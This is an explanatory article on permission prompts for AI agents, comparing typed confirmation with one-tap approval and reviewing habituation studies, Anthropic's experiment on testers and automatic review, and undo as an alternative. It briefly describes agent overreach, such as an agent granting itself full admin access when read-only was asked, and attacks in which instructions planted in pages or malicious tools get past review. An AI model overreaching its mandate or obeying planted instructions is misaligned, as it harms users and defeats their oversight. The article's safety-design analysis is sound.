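# Typed Confirmation and One-Tap Approval for Sensitive Permissions

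## Permission prompts and the ways of confirming them

A permission prompt is a message that stops an action until a person allows or refuses it. Many prompts accept one-tap approval, meaning a single click, tap or keypress. Others require typed confirmation, where the person must type a required text, such as a name, a number or the scope of what they are granting, before the action goes ahead. Designers hope the typing will make people check what they are about to approve. Versions of typed confirmation appear in security warnings, hospital ordering systems and sign-in screens. Since 2025, the same design choice has come up for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as run commands, send email or change files.

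Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a Python project. The agent edits a file, then shows a prompt for permission to run the project's tests with the command `python -m pytest`. The programmer can allow the command once, always allow that exact command, or allow every command that begins with "python", which is the command that starts Python programs. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a similar menu in Microsoft's code editor. "Allow Once" is the default, and a dropdown lets the user allow either the exact command or a suggested opening part of it, for the current session or permanently.

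Allowing the command once does not approve any later command. The other two choices are standing permissions, which also let future actions run without a new prompt. The user sets the breadth and duration of a standing permission separately. In VS Code's *Your first agent session*, the breadth can be one exact command, any command with a given prefix (its opening words), or all commands, and the duration can be the current session, the current project, or always. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a similar way. Anthropic explains that when a user picks "don't ask again" for a test command, the program saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same project.

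A pattern is a short expression that defines what a standing permission covers. In `python *`, for instance, the asterisk stands for any text. Small differences in a pattern matter a good deal. JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist* gives the example of a rule with the prefix "git", the name of a common tool for tracking changes to code. The rule allows both `git status`, which reports on the state of a project, and `git push`, which sends the programmer's work to another computer.

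### Why "python" permits any code

A Python command's effect depends almost entirely on what follows "python". According to Python's *Command line and environment*, this can be the name of a script or module, or the option `-c` followed by the code itself. An agent with permission to run any command that begins with "python" can therefore run the tests, but it can also run a line of code that empties the home folder, or write a new script and run it, without a prompt. The programmer wanted to stop answering prompts about tests, but has in effect approved any program the agent writes.

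Python programs can also start other programs, so the permission extends to whatever the programmer's own account can reach, unless the operating system restricts the program's file and network access with a sandbox. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command, and reports that 43% of active command-line users had one in June 2026.

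Better matching would not fix this. The permission systems already have some protection against a second command hidden in an approved one. *Permissions*, from the documentation for the coding tool Kiro, describes how the tool splits a chained command and checks each part, so that a rule for `npm test *` does not also approve a download from an attacker's site added after a semicolon. But the check covers only the text of the command. Lecture slides from UT Austin likewise explain that the rules govern the agent's calls to its tools but not the processes those calls start.

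Permission rules can miss other ways of performing an action they block. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes built-in rules in the code editor that no setting can override, including one that blocks the shell command for recursively deleting the home directory. A short piece of Python would delete the same directory without containing that command, so the rule would not match it. Similarly, Anthropic warns that Claude Code's rules against reading or editing certain files do not apply to a Python script that opens those files itself.

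OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises precise prefixes, such as "cargo test", over broad ones, such as "python". But even an exact command can allow more than it seems to. `python -m pytest` runs whatever the project's test files contain, and the agent may be able to edit those files, so a programmer who permanently allows the command also approves any tests added later.

As of December 2026, people who have never typed a command face versions of the same choice. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one that notices a price drop on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's agent, Muse, can send email and buy things, and according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in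 the UK* (2026), it will ask for approval before doing either.

Consumer products seldom show patterns, but they do offer standing permissions. According to Infobae's *Cómo usar un agente de IA para comprar sin perder el control* (2026), Muse's prompts let the user allow an action once, for the task, for the site or always, or deny it. Meta still requires approval for every purchase. ChatGPT offers "Allow low-risk actions", which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* defines as approval of the current action and of future low-risk ones through the same connected account. A user who picks it relies on OpenAI to decide which actions are low-risk.

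### From one tap to typing the scope

Confirmation friction is any effort or delay that a designer adds on purpose between a request and its approval. Say the programmer has chosen to allow everything that begins with "python", in a project named "billing". In rough order of effort, the interface could ask for any of these:

1. One tap on "Allow".
2. A second click, after a box that asks "Are you sure?"
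3. A wait, because the "Allow" button stays inactive for a few seconds.
4. A swipe across the screen or a long press, which a stray touch is unlikely to produce.
5. A fixed word, such as "confirm", which is the same for every request.
6. The name of the target, here "billing".
7. The scope of the permission, here something like "any python command".

The order is only approximate, since a ten-second wait may well annoy people more than typing a short word. The break between typing a fixed word and typing a name is sharper. With every method up to the fixed word, a person can respond the same way whatever the request is. To type a name or a scope, they have to take something from the request itself, even if they only copy it, and that may be why typing helps in the cases where it does.

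GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, makes owners type a repository's name before they delete it. A repository is a project's files and their history. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, the owner opens the settings, scrolls down to the "Danger Zone" section and clicks to delete the repository. The owner then clicks once to state the intention and again to confirm having read the warnings. One warning is that deleting a private repository also deletes all its forks, the copies that other people have made. Finally, the owner types the repository's name and clicks the delete button.

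GitHub says it asks owners to type the repository's name to verify that it is the correct one. This only guards against deleting the wrong project. To acknowledge the consequences of deleting the right one, an owner only has to click, and can do so in a hurry without reading about them.

The coding tools require the most confirmation for standing permissions and let users approve single actions with one tap. VS Code's "Allow all" setting lets the agent run every tool without asking. According to VS Code, a warning dialog appears the first time a user selects it, so the user confirms the setting but not the actions that follow. In Kiro, clicking "Always allow" expands the prompt to show a suggested pattern and where it will apply. The user can narrow the pattern or accept it with one more click, and so sees the scope without having to type it.

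Identity checks do not fit on this scale. Users of ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for things, can approve a purchase with Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. A fingerprint shows who approved the purchase, but it is no evidence that the person looked at the total.

### Four outcomes, and why the approval rate is a poor guide

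Judging whether extra friction improves decisions requires a definition of a good decision. *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, says prompts should make sure that a site's access matches what the user intends and expects. For agents, a harmful request is then roughly one that the user would refuse if they understood it. Some harmful requests come from attackers, who plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Others come from overreach, when the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

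A request is harmful or harmless, and the person approves or refuses it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Person refuses | Person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | The prompt has prevented harm | The harm goes ahead |
| Harmless, useful request | Wrongful refusal | The work goes ahead |

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. Wrongful refusal includes abandonment, as when someone sees a text box and gives up on a safe task. Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals rarely do equal harm. A wrongful refusal often wastes a minute or two, whereas an email cannot be unsent once the agent has sent it, as Infobae reports from Meta's guidance.

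The same four outcomes apply in automatic review, where a model instead of a person decides whether each agent action may run. Some products combine model and human review. Under VS Code's "Assisted permissions" setting, a language model assesses each action and passes any it does not approve to the user.

A company can easily measure the approval rate, the share of prompts that people approve, because it can count approvals without knowing which requests were harmful. If typed confirmation lowers this rate, people are not necessarily deciding more carefully, as an invented example shows. An agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, to each of three people.

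| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps through most prompts | 3 of 20 | 27 of 980 | 97% | 15% |
| Has to type, and often gives up | 3 of 20 | 97 of 980 | 90% | 15% |
| Reads each request | 15 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 97.5% | 75% |

The person who often gives up has the lowest approval rate and catches no more harmful requests than the person who taps through. In that case, typing only adds 70 wrongful refusals. The careful reader catches five times as many harmful requests as either of the others and has the highest approval rate.

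Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, which would be habituation, the decline in attention to a message that a person has seen many times. The suspicion is reasonable, but attentive users would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the requests were fine, and Anthropic grants that most requests probably are. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This may show that users read plans more closely, but it may also show that they have opinions about plans and reject one as an ordinary way of asking for another.

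Usage logs alone are not enough to measure the catch rate, because someone has to establish which requests were harmful. Experimenters usually plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count the refusals. A full comparison must also count refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise a design that led people to refuse everything would score best.

Standing permissions also distort the approval rate, because it counts only requests that produce a prompt. Once the programmer has allowed every command that begins with "python", routine test runs are no longer counted, and neither is any harmful Python command. The remaining prompts concern less familiar actions, and the programmer may well refuse more of them. The approval rate would then fall while the agent ran more code that nobody had looked at.

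## Why people approve requests without reading them

A run of harmless prompts is enough to cause habituation. On the first morning with a new agent, the programmer sees a request to run the tests, reads the command, considers it and clicks "Allow". The tenth request looks the same and is just as harmless. By the fiftieth, the programmer clicks as soon as the box appears and reads the command afterwards, if at all. The fifty-first may be a request to delete a folder, but the box looks the same and the button is in the same place, so the programmer clicks just as fast.

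Anthony Vance, an information systems researcher, has run a series of experiments on how people habituate to security warnings. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues explain habituation with a theory from neurobiology. When people first see something, the brain forms a mental model of it, then automatically and unconsciously compares later sights with that model. If they match, people pay less attention. Researchers have found habituation in every organism they have studied, down to single-celled protozoa, and it is mostly useful because it saves attention for whatever is new. But in a permission prompt, the new part may be only a few characters in a familiar box, so people can miss it.

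### From a brain scanner to an app store

Vance and colleagues studied how habituation develops by showing security warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner for half an hour on each of five consecutive days. They also tracked the participants' eye movements. Brain activity and the number of places where people's eyes rested both dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling through the week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up the loss. The researchers concluded that habituation is an automatic response, not wilful carelessness. However, the participants had nothing at stake, and they rated how serious each warning seemed instead of deciding whether to approve something.

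The same group then ran a field experiment in which people did have to decide. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. The students used their own phones and an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and they knew they might lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

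The 102 students in the analysis rejected 87% of the risky requests at the start and 64% after three weeks. They saw fewer than five permission screens a day on average, far fewer than a programmer may get from an agent in an hour.

Two results make it less likely that the students approved risky requests simply because they had learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. At the end of the experiment, they still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7, compared with 2 for the safe ones. For about half of the students, the researchers also kept changing the screen's appearance, with new colours or animations, while drawing the permissions from the same list. After three weeks, that group still rejected 76% of risky requests, compared with 55% in the group whose screen always looked the same. Students who had stopped caring about the permissions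 would have had little reason to reject more requests because the screen looked different.

Habituation can also spread to a prompt people have never seen. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". Each person saw only one security warning, which appeared in place of the score after either the first or the fifteenth picture, and the task ended there.

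One of the warnings asked for permission to use the person's location, in a box that looked much like the score box. Based on the odds the researchers report, about 25% of people accepted it when it came first, and about 46% did after dismissing 14 score boxes. They also responded about a second faster. Acceptance showed no such increase for two other messages, which looked quite different from the score box. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and people responded to it no faster after 15 pictures than after one. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have sped up because they became absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

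So a hundred prompts about tests may weaken an agent user's attention to the first prompt about a payment if the prompts look alike. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, covers three further experiments, in which a different appearance or a different way of responding reduced the carry-over. Typing instead of clicking may help for the same reason, at least until people get used to typing as well.

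Bad timing can have a similar effect even without repetition. BYU's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016) describes research with Google Chrome engineers in which up to 90% of users disregarded messages that appeared at a bad moment, such as while they were typing or watching a video. The researchers attribute this to dual-task interference, the difficulty of doing even two simple things at once. Agents tend to ask for permission at such moments, because people use them so they can do something else while the agent works.

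### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people catch a dangerous request from an AI agent. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, which took place in an environment created only for that study. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

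Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, the automatic review in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
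| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. There is little sign here that people catch what the software misses. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. That 5% is just six refusals, too few to say much about the difference, and people might do better if automatic review left them with only a handful of prompts to read.

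The testers also did worse in long sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The decline that Vance's group measured is better evidence of habituation because they followed the same students for three weeks.

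It is hard to say how far the 13.6% applies elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own projects or risking their own files, which probably made them less careful than a programmer at work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the automatic reviewer that did better, and it chose the commands, the testers and the measure. None of this seems likely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but a different set of commands could well have produced a smaller gap.

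The choice of commands matters most when the danger depends on what the user wanted, not on the command itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, reports that automatic review missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user intended. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

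Users have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant, but a clearly dangerous command in an artificial project gives them little chance to use that knowledge. Anthropic itself describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews each action, and advises against replacing that review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the experiment. For the earlier version, it reports that automatic review wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. If the current version is similar, auto mode did not reach 89% just by blocking everything.

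### Why users reject plans so much more often

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. These rates would differ even if users read plans and prompts equally closely.

A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough for a user to reject it. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, the same share as for permission prompts. If a plan has 16 steps and the objections are independent, the probability that the user approves it is 0.97^16, or about 61%. The user would then reject about 39% of plans without paying them any more attention than permission prompts. Real plans vary in length, and users may let small flaws pass, so this calculation only illustrates how easily the gap could arise.

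Unlike rejecting a plan, refusing a command interrupts work already under way. Plans are also mostly in ordinary language, and they appear less often than prompts, so users have less chance to habituate to them. To isolate the effect of attention, an experimenter would have to show the same action to two similar groups at the same point in the work, to one as a plan and to the other as a command prompt, and count how often each group refused it.

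Changes in approval rates over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in its earlier article that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Since then, users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or users may have changed their settings so that different actions produce prompts.

### Prompts that a careful reader would also approve

People approve some harmful requests because the prompt does not show the harm. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 tools. They counted the user's review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but the prompt showed a command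 without its effect on the user's files. A few reports fall into both groups.

One of the uninformative prompts was a request to approve `python3 setup.py`. Programmers often run scripts with that name to install software, and the command looks the same whether or not someone has hidden malicious code in the script. Typing the command by hand would not have revealed the malicious code either.

A long command can be just as hard to judge. In another example, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows one line of commands that check that the file exists, edit it and search it for the result. The user can also choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. To answer sensibly, the user has to work out what the whole line does and what else the agent could do with `sed -i` later.

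Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who accepts that people tire of confirming things, describes an attack that might also get past automatic review. The instructions for a piece of software tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, but the download tool is malicious and sends the user's data to an attacker. Even a person who read the whole prompt would see a plausible preparation step.

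*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge a request may not be in the requested action. For example, an agent might ask to email a sales report to a supplier. This may be unsafe if the agent pasted customer records into the report twenty minutes earlier, but a prompt that shows only the recipient and the file name would not show this.

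The 290 reports do not show how much harm comes from inattention and how much from uninformative prompts. The 80 users who let the agent act without asking had no prompt to ignore, and the 31 who saw an uninformative prompt may or may not have read it. Neither group includes people who approve a clear prompt without reading it, which is the behavior Anthropic's experiment tried to measure. People also tend to post about disasters and not about the many approvals that went fine, so the reports cannot be used to estimate rates.

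Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems reinforce each other, and that frequent, uninformative prompts push people towards allowing everything. This is plausible, because someone who reads twenty prompts and learns nothing from them has a good reason to skip the next one.

There is some evidence that people judge requests better when they understand them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In one version, 34 participants had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. The prompts described the actions in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Seven of the actions were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

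These participants' choices suggest that they read the requests rather than clicking "Allow" automatically. They refused 59.6% of the overreach and still allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. Only 12% stopped the agent from calling the airport to confirm a flight, but 79% stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling.

The plain language of Yan's prompts may not explain the gap between that study's 59.6% and the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's session had only 18 prompts, which left little time for habituation. More than a third of them were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single bad command among dozens of good ones. Yan also had no comparison group with technical prompts.

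### When one request in a thousand is harmful

Suppose that one in every 1,000 permission prompts is harmful. This figure is invented, and the true rate will depend on the agent and the work. A programmer who answers 10,000 prompts would then see about ten harmful ones and, at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, approve eight or nine of them. At 100 prompts a day, the programmer would approve a harmful action about once every twelve working days.

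| Reviewer in Anthropic's experiment | Catch rate | Harmful requests approved per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 9.5 |
| Testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% | 8.3 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 1.1 |

Most of the harm would remain even at the testers' best rate. If the difference between the early and late rates reflects habituation at all, taking breaks or limiting sessions to a few dozen prompts would prevent about one harmful approval per 10,000 prompts.

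The same assumption shows why habituation is so hard to avoid. On about nine working days in ten, none of the programmer's 100 prompts is harmful, so clicking "Allow" every time is the right choice. Participants in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that pace, a programmer would spend more than two hours reading prompts for every harmful request they came across. That time is well spent if the request would have wiped a company's database, but not if it would have caused ten minutes of repair work, and the programmer cannot know which it will be without reading.

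Many developers seem to choose where to be careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny depended partly on how much people trusted the agent, how important the task was and how pressed they were for time. Some people who approve requests without reading them closely are therefore deciding where to focus their attention. The researchers also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a settled preference.

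Developers are not especially good at choosing which requests to review carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet and other outside services, and still 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. These figures are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent developers in general, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

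Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful with approvals. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could have led people both to hear about more problems and to approve more requests. Warning people about the dangers of agents is therefore unlikely to help much on its own.

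Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read sensitive files without looking closely. The survey cannot show whether inspecting diffs made them more careful or whether they inspected diffs because they were already careful. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff helps because it gives developers something concrete to check before they approve.

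## What retyping adds to a tap

Suppose the programmer asks the agent to delete an old test project called "billing-test", and the agent confuses it with "billing", the project that customers depend on. A prompt appears: "Delete project billing?" If one tap is enough, a programmer who answers by reflex loses the wrong project. If the prompt also requires the project's name, typing it could prevent the loss in four ways:

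1. It interrupts a learned motion. The programmer's hand moves to click, there is nothing to click yet, and the pause may lead to a second look.
2. It forces the eyes onto the text, because it is hard to copy a word without looking at it.
3. It adds a few seconds in which the programmer may have second thoughts.
4. It shows that the programmer knows which project the deletion should affect, as long as the prompt does not give the name away.

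Interruption, reading and delay help only if the programmer then notices the error. A test of knowledge can catch the error even if the programmer doesn't notice it. If the prompt asked "Which project do you want to delete?" without displaying a name, the programmer would type "billing-test" from memory, and the software would stop because this didn't match the agent's request to delete "billing". But if the prompt displays "billing" above the text box, the programmer can copy it and pass the check.

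### Telling the four effects apart

The best prompt design depends on which effect makes typing helpful. If typing helps only by adding time, for instance, a button that stays inactive for the same length of time would help just as much without making people type. An experimenter could test this by giving similar groups of people prompts that produce only some of the effects.

| What the person has to do | Interrupts the click | Draws the eyes to the name | Adds time | Tests knowledge of the target |
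|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a button that moves each time | Yes | No | Hardly | No |
| Wait for the button to become active | At first | No | Yes | No |
| Type "delete" | At first | No | Yes | No |
| Copy a name that the prompt displays | At first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type the name from memory | At first | No | Yes | Yes |

Delay is the easiest effect to isolate. One group retypes the name, and another waits just as long for the button to become active. If both groups refuse the same share of wrong deletions, the delay probably explains the whole benefit of retyping.

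If typing helps by interrupting a routine, the benefit should wear off. Typing "delete" would help about as much as copying the name on the first day, but much less after three weeks, once people typed the word by habit. A button that moved around the screen would also help. In Vance's app-store experiment, students rejected more risky requests when the screen kept changing, which suggests that interrupting a routine can work without typing, although the new colours may also have drawn their attention to the text.

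If typing works by making people read, they should catch errors in the words they type and miss errors elsewhere in the same prompt. An experiment could test this by putting the wrong project name in some prompts, and the right project name with the wrong server in others. Retyping the project name should help people catch the wrong project name but not the wrong server. Tracking people's eyes, or asking them afterwards what they had just deleted, would give more direct evidence of what they read.

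The experimenter would test for knowledge by hiding the name from one group and showing it to another. People who type the name from memory should stop nearly all wrong-target requests, and their catch rate should stay high after fifty prompts, because the comparison does not depend on their attention. They would probably also refuse more harmless requests by accident, because people forget or misspell exact names.

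Researchers have compared some of these designs in security dialogs. A finding about typing in general is hard to apply elsewhere, though, because typing a fixed word is a very different task from typing a name from memory.

### Words, names and patterns

The simplest version of typed confirmation requires a fixed word. Uxcel's *Typing confirmation vs. clicking a button*, a lesson for interface designers, recommends making people type "delete" or re-enter their password before deleting an account, so that they have a chance to reconsider. That may well work for something people do rarely, like deleting an account, but someone who deletes ten projects in an afternoon will soon type "delete" as readily as they used to click.

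Habits of this kind form quickly. InformIT's *Bad UI of the Week* reports that when Apple's Safari browser began to ask for confirmation before closing a tab with a half-completed form, users learned to press Command-W to close the tab and then Enter straight away to dismiss the question. Typing six letters takes longer to learn than pressing one key, but perhaps not much longer for a good typist. Norman points out in *The Design of Everyday Things* that skilled typists type fast without conscious attention while composing the words.

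The name of the target changes from one request to the next, so it is harder to type by habit. It also identifies the part of the command that people tend to neglect. Norman, a psychologist who writes about design, argues that people confirming a command think mostly about the action, which they are sure they want, and not about its target. Someone who has decided to delete a file will readily confirm the deletion, but if there is an error, it is usually that they chose the wrong file.

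People sometimes choose the right item but the wrong action. A writer for Salon accidentally deleted a memo while trying to send it wirelessly from a Pilot, an early handheld computer. The writer chose "Delete Memo" from the menu, mistaking it for "Beam Memo", then, with beaming in mind, misread the confirmation question as "Beam current memo?" and clicked "OK". Having to type "delete" would very likely have helped, but typing the memo's title would not, because it was the right memo. A prompt can cover both kinds of error by requiring the action and the item's name, as in "delete billing", which takes only a few more letters.

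Repetitive work also means typing the same name repeatedly. If an agent spends the whole week in one project, every request concerns "billing", and by Wednesday the programmer can type that name with as little thought as tapping a button.

With a standing permission, the text to type could be the pattern itself. Some coding tools write a rule for every command that begins with "python" as `python:*`. A programmer who copies that pattern has almost certainly looked at it, but may not know what the asterisk does or that the rule lets the agent run any code it writes. The programmer might believe, for example, that the rule covers only the tests.

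Chromium's guidance for browser permissions suggests that this confusion would be common. People think about what a permission will let them do, not about technical capabilities, and a prompt has little room to explain the risks. Spelling out the scope in ordinary words, such as "any python program", would help some people, but they could still copy the words without understanding them. Asking whether the rule would let the agent delete a folder, for instance, would be a real test of understanding, but it would be slow, and people would learn the answer after a few tries.

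In Chromium, the user picks a Bluetooth device from a list before a website can connect to it. This takes more thought than clicking "Allow", but according to Chromium, users welcome it because choosing a device is a natural part of connecting one. A coding tool could use typing in the same way, by letting the programmer write the rule in an empty box instead of copying a suggested `python:*`. Someone who only wants to run tests might then write `python -m pytest`, and the agent would get no more than that. Because the typed rule would set the limit, it would help even if the programmer gave little thought to the danger. However, an impatient programmer could still write `python:*`, and an inexperienced one may not know how to write a rule at all.

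### Pasting, long strings and people who find typing hard

Most of these benefits disappear if people can avoid typing. A programmer can double-click the name in the prompt, copy it and paste it into the box. That still takes a few seconds, but it can become automatic, and the programmer only has to find the name, not read it. If the software fills in the text in advance, the programmer only has to tap. Autocomplete comes close to this, because one letter may be enough to bring up the rest.

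A designer can block pasting, but this also hinders people who rely on dictation or other software to enter text. Requiring shorter text is gentler, since hardly anyone bothers to paste a seven-letter word. People are more likely to paste a long file path, and those who type it have more chances to make an error.

Longer text does not necessarily make people check more carefully. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) had 65 people compare four- or six-character codes on two screens before approving a sign-in. In the trials on a computer, people wrongly approved 49.5% of mismatches with the short codes and 50.2% with the long ones. More than half preferred the short codes, and about a fifth preferred the long ones. Participants compared the codes rather than typing them, so the result is only weak evidence about typing errors.

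Typing is also much harder for some people than for others. *DuoLungo* (2026) is a study of Duo, a sign-in service that many organisations use. About 74% of participants described tapping a notification as fine or only a minor inconvenience. They felt more negatively about entering a code, mostly as one would expect of a longer task. Someone with a tremor, dyslexia or poor eyesight may take several times as long to enter the same code.

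Retyping is especially hard for blind people when the text is on one device and the box is on another. They have to listen to a number on the computer, remember it, find the right field on the phone and enter it. *Broken Access* (2026) is about the problems screen-reader users have with sign-in steps like this. Time limits make these problems worse. Microsoft (2025) changed its sign-in app after customers reported accessibility problems with the time allowed to approve a request.

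For these users, typed confirmation may cause wrongful refusals that don't reflect their judgment. An average over all users would hide this, so a trial of typed confirmation should report completion rates separately for people who use assistive software. Many of them would find it easier to choose the right name from a short list, but someone picking at random from three names would be right a third of the time.

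### The case for undo

Interface designers were arguing about confirmation long before AI agents existed. Jef Raskin, who began the Macintosh project at Apple, was its best-known critic. In *Looking for a Humane Interface* (1997), Raskin starts from the premise that people can be conscious of only one thing at a time, so if they do two things at once, at least one must be automatic. He wanted software to let people operate the computer by habit and keep their minds on their work.

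Confirmation boxes work badly once clicking them becomes a habit. For a person who has closed a hundred files and clicked "OK" each time, confirming has become the last part of closing. van Rossum (2005) notes in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* that on the one occasion when people should have second thoughts, they have them only after clicking. Raskin's remedy, as Salon (2000) reported in an article on his book *The Humane Interface*, was a better undo command. The computer should do what the person asks at once and let them take it back.

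Raskin's son Aza applied the argument to typed confirmation in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. His example is Guild Wars, an online game that made players type a character's name before deleting it. He objects that typing is annoying and slow, and that it makes people concentrate on the typing instead of on whether they want to lose the character. He concedes that the annoyance and slowness matter little for something players do so rarely.

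The complaint about attention is more serious, but how much it matters depends on the error. If the programmer wants to delete "billing-test" and has to type "billing", paying attention to the letters helps them notice that they have the wrong project. But typing the right project's name won't remind a programmer who has forgotten that a colleague still uses it.

Norman makes a related distinction between slips, in which people do something they did not intend, and mistakes, in which they intend the wrong thing. Suppose a writer means to type a capital W but presses Command-W, which closes the window. The confirmation box surprises the writer, who cancels. Now suppose the writer means to close a window of old notes, but a different window is active. The writer expects the box, confirms without reading it, and loses the wrong document. Norman concludes that warnings are surprisingly ineffective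 against mistakes.

Both critics were writing about commands that came from the user. Confirmation then means asking people whether they meant what they just said, and Norman observes that they are usually certain at that point. With an AI agent, the request comes from the software, so the prompt is the programmer's first chance to decide whether to delete "billing". That weakens the objection for single actions, although approval becomes a habit after fifty prompts. Standing permissions are closer to Norman's case. By the time the text box appears, the programmer has already decided on "always allow", usually to get rid of the prompts.

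The objection still leaves room for confirming actions that can't be undone. Norman himself advises letting people reverse an action or, where that is impossible, making it harder to perform. *Forgive the User*, from the guidelines for the GNOME desktop, reserves confirmation for very dangerous actions that have no undo. Microsoft's *To confirm is useless to undo divine* says the worst confirmations are for actions that people can easily reverse, such as moving a file to the Recycle Bin. In an example from W3C's *Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, a guide to making websites accessible, a webmail program moves deleted messages to a trash folder and asks for confirmation only when the user empties the trash.

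A programmer can undo much of what a coding agent does. If the project has a version history, they can restore an earlier version of a file, and some services let them recover deleted data for a while. But nobody can make a password secret again after the agent has sent it to the wrong server.

A standing permission can look more reversible than it is. The programmer can remove the rule `python:*` at any time so that the agent needs approval again, but this doesn't undo what programs have already done. A designer can better judge whether one tap is enough by asking whether the user could repair the worst thing the agent could do before the permission is withdrawn. Asking only whether the user can withdraw it will lead the designer to conclude that one tap is enough.

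### Number matching in sign-in apps

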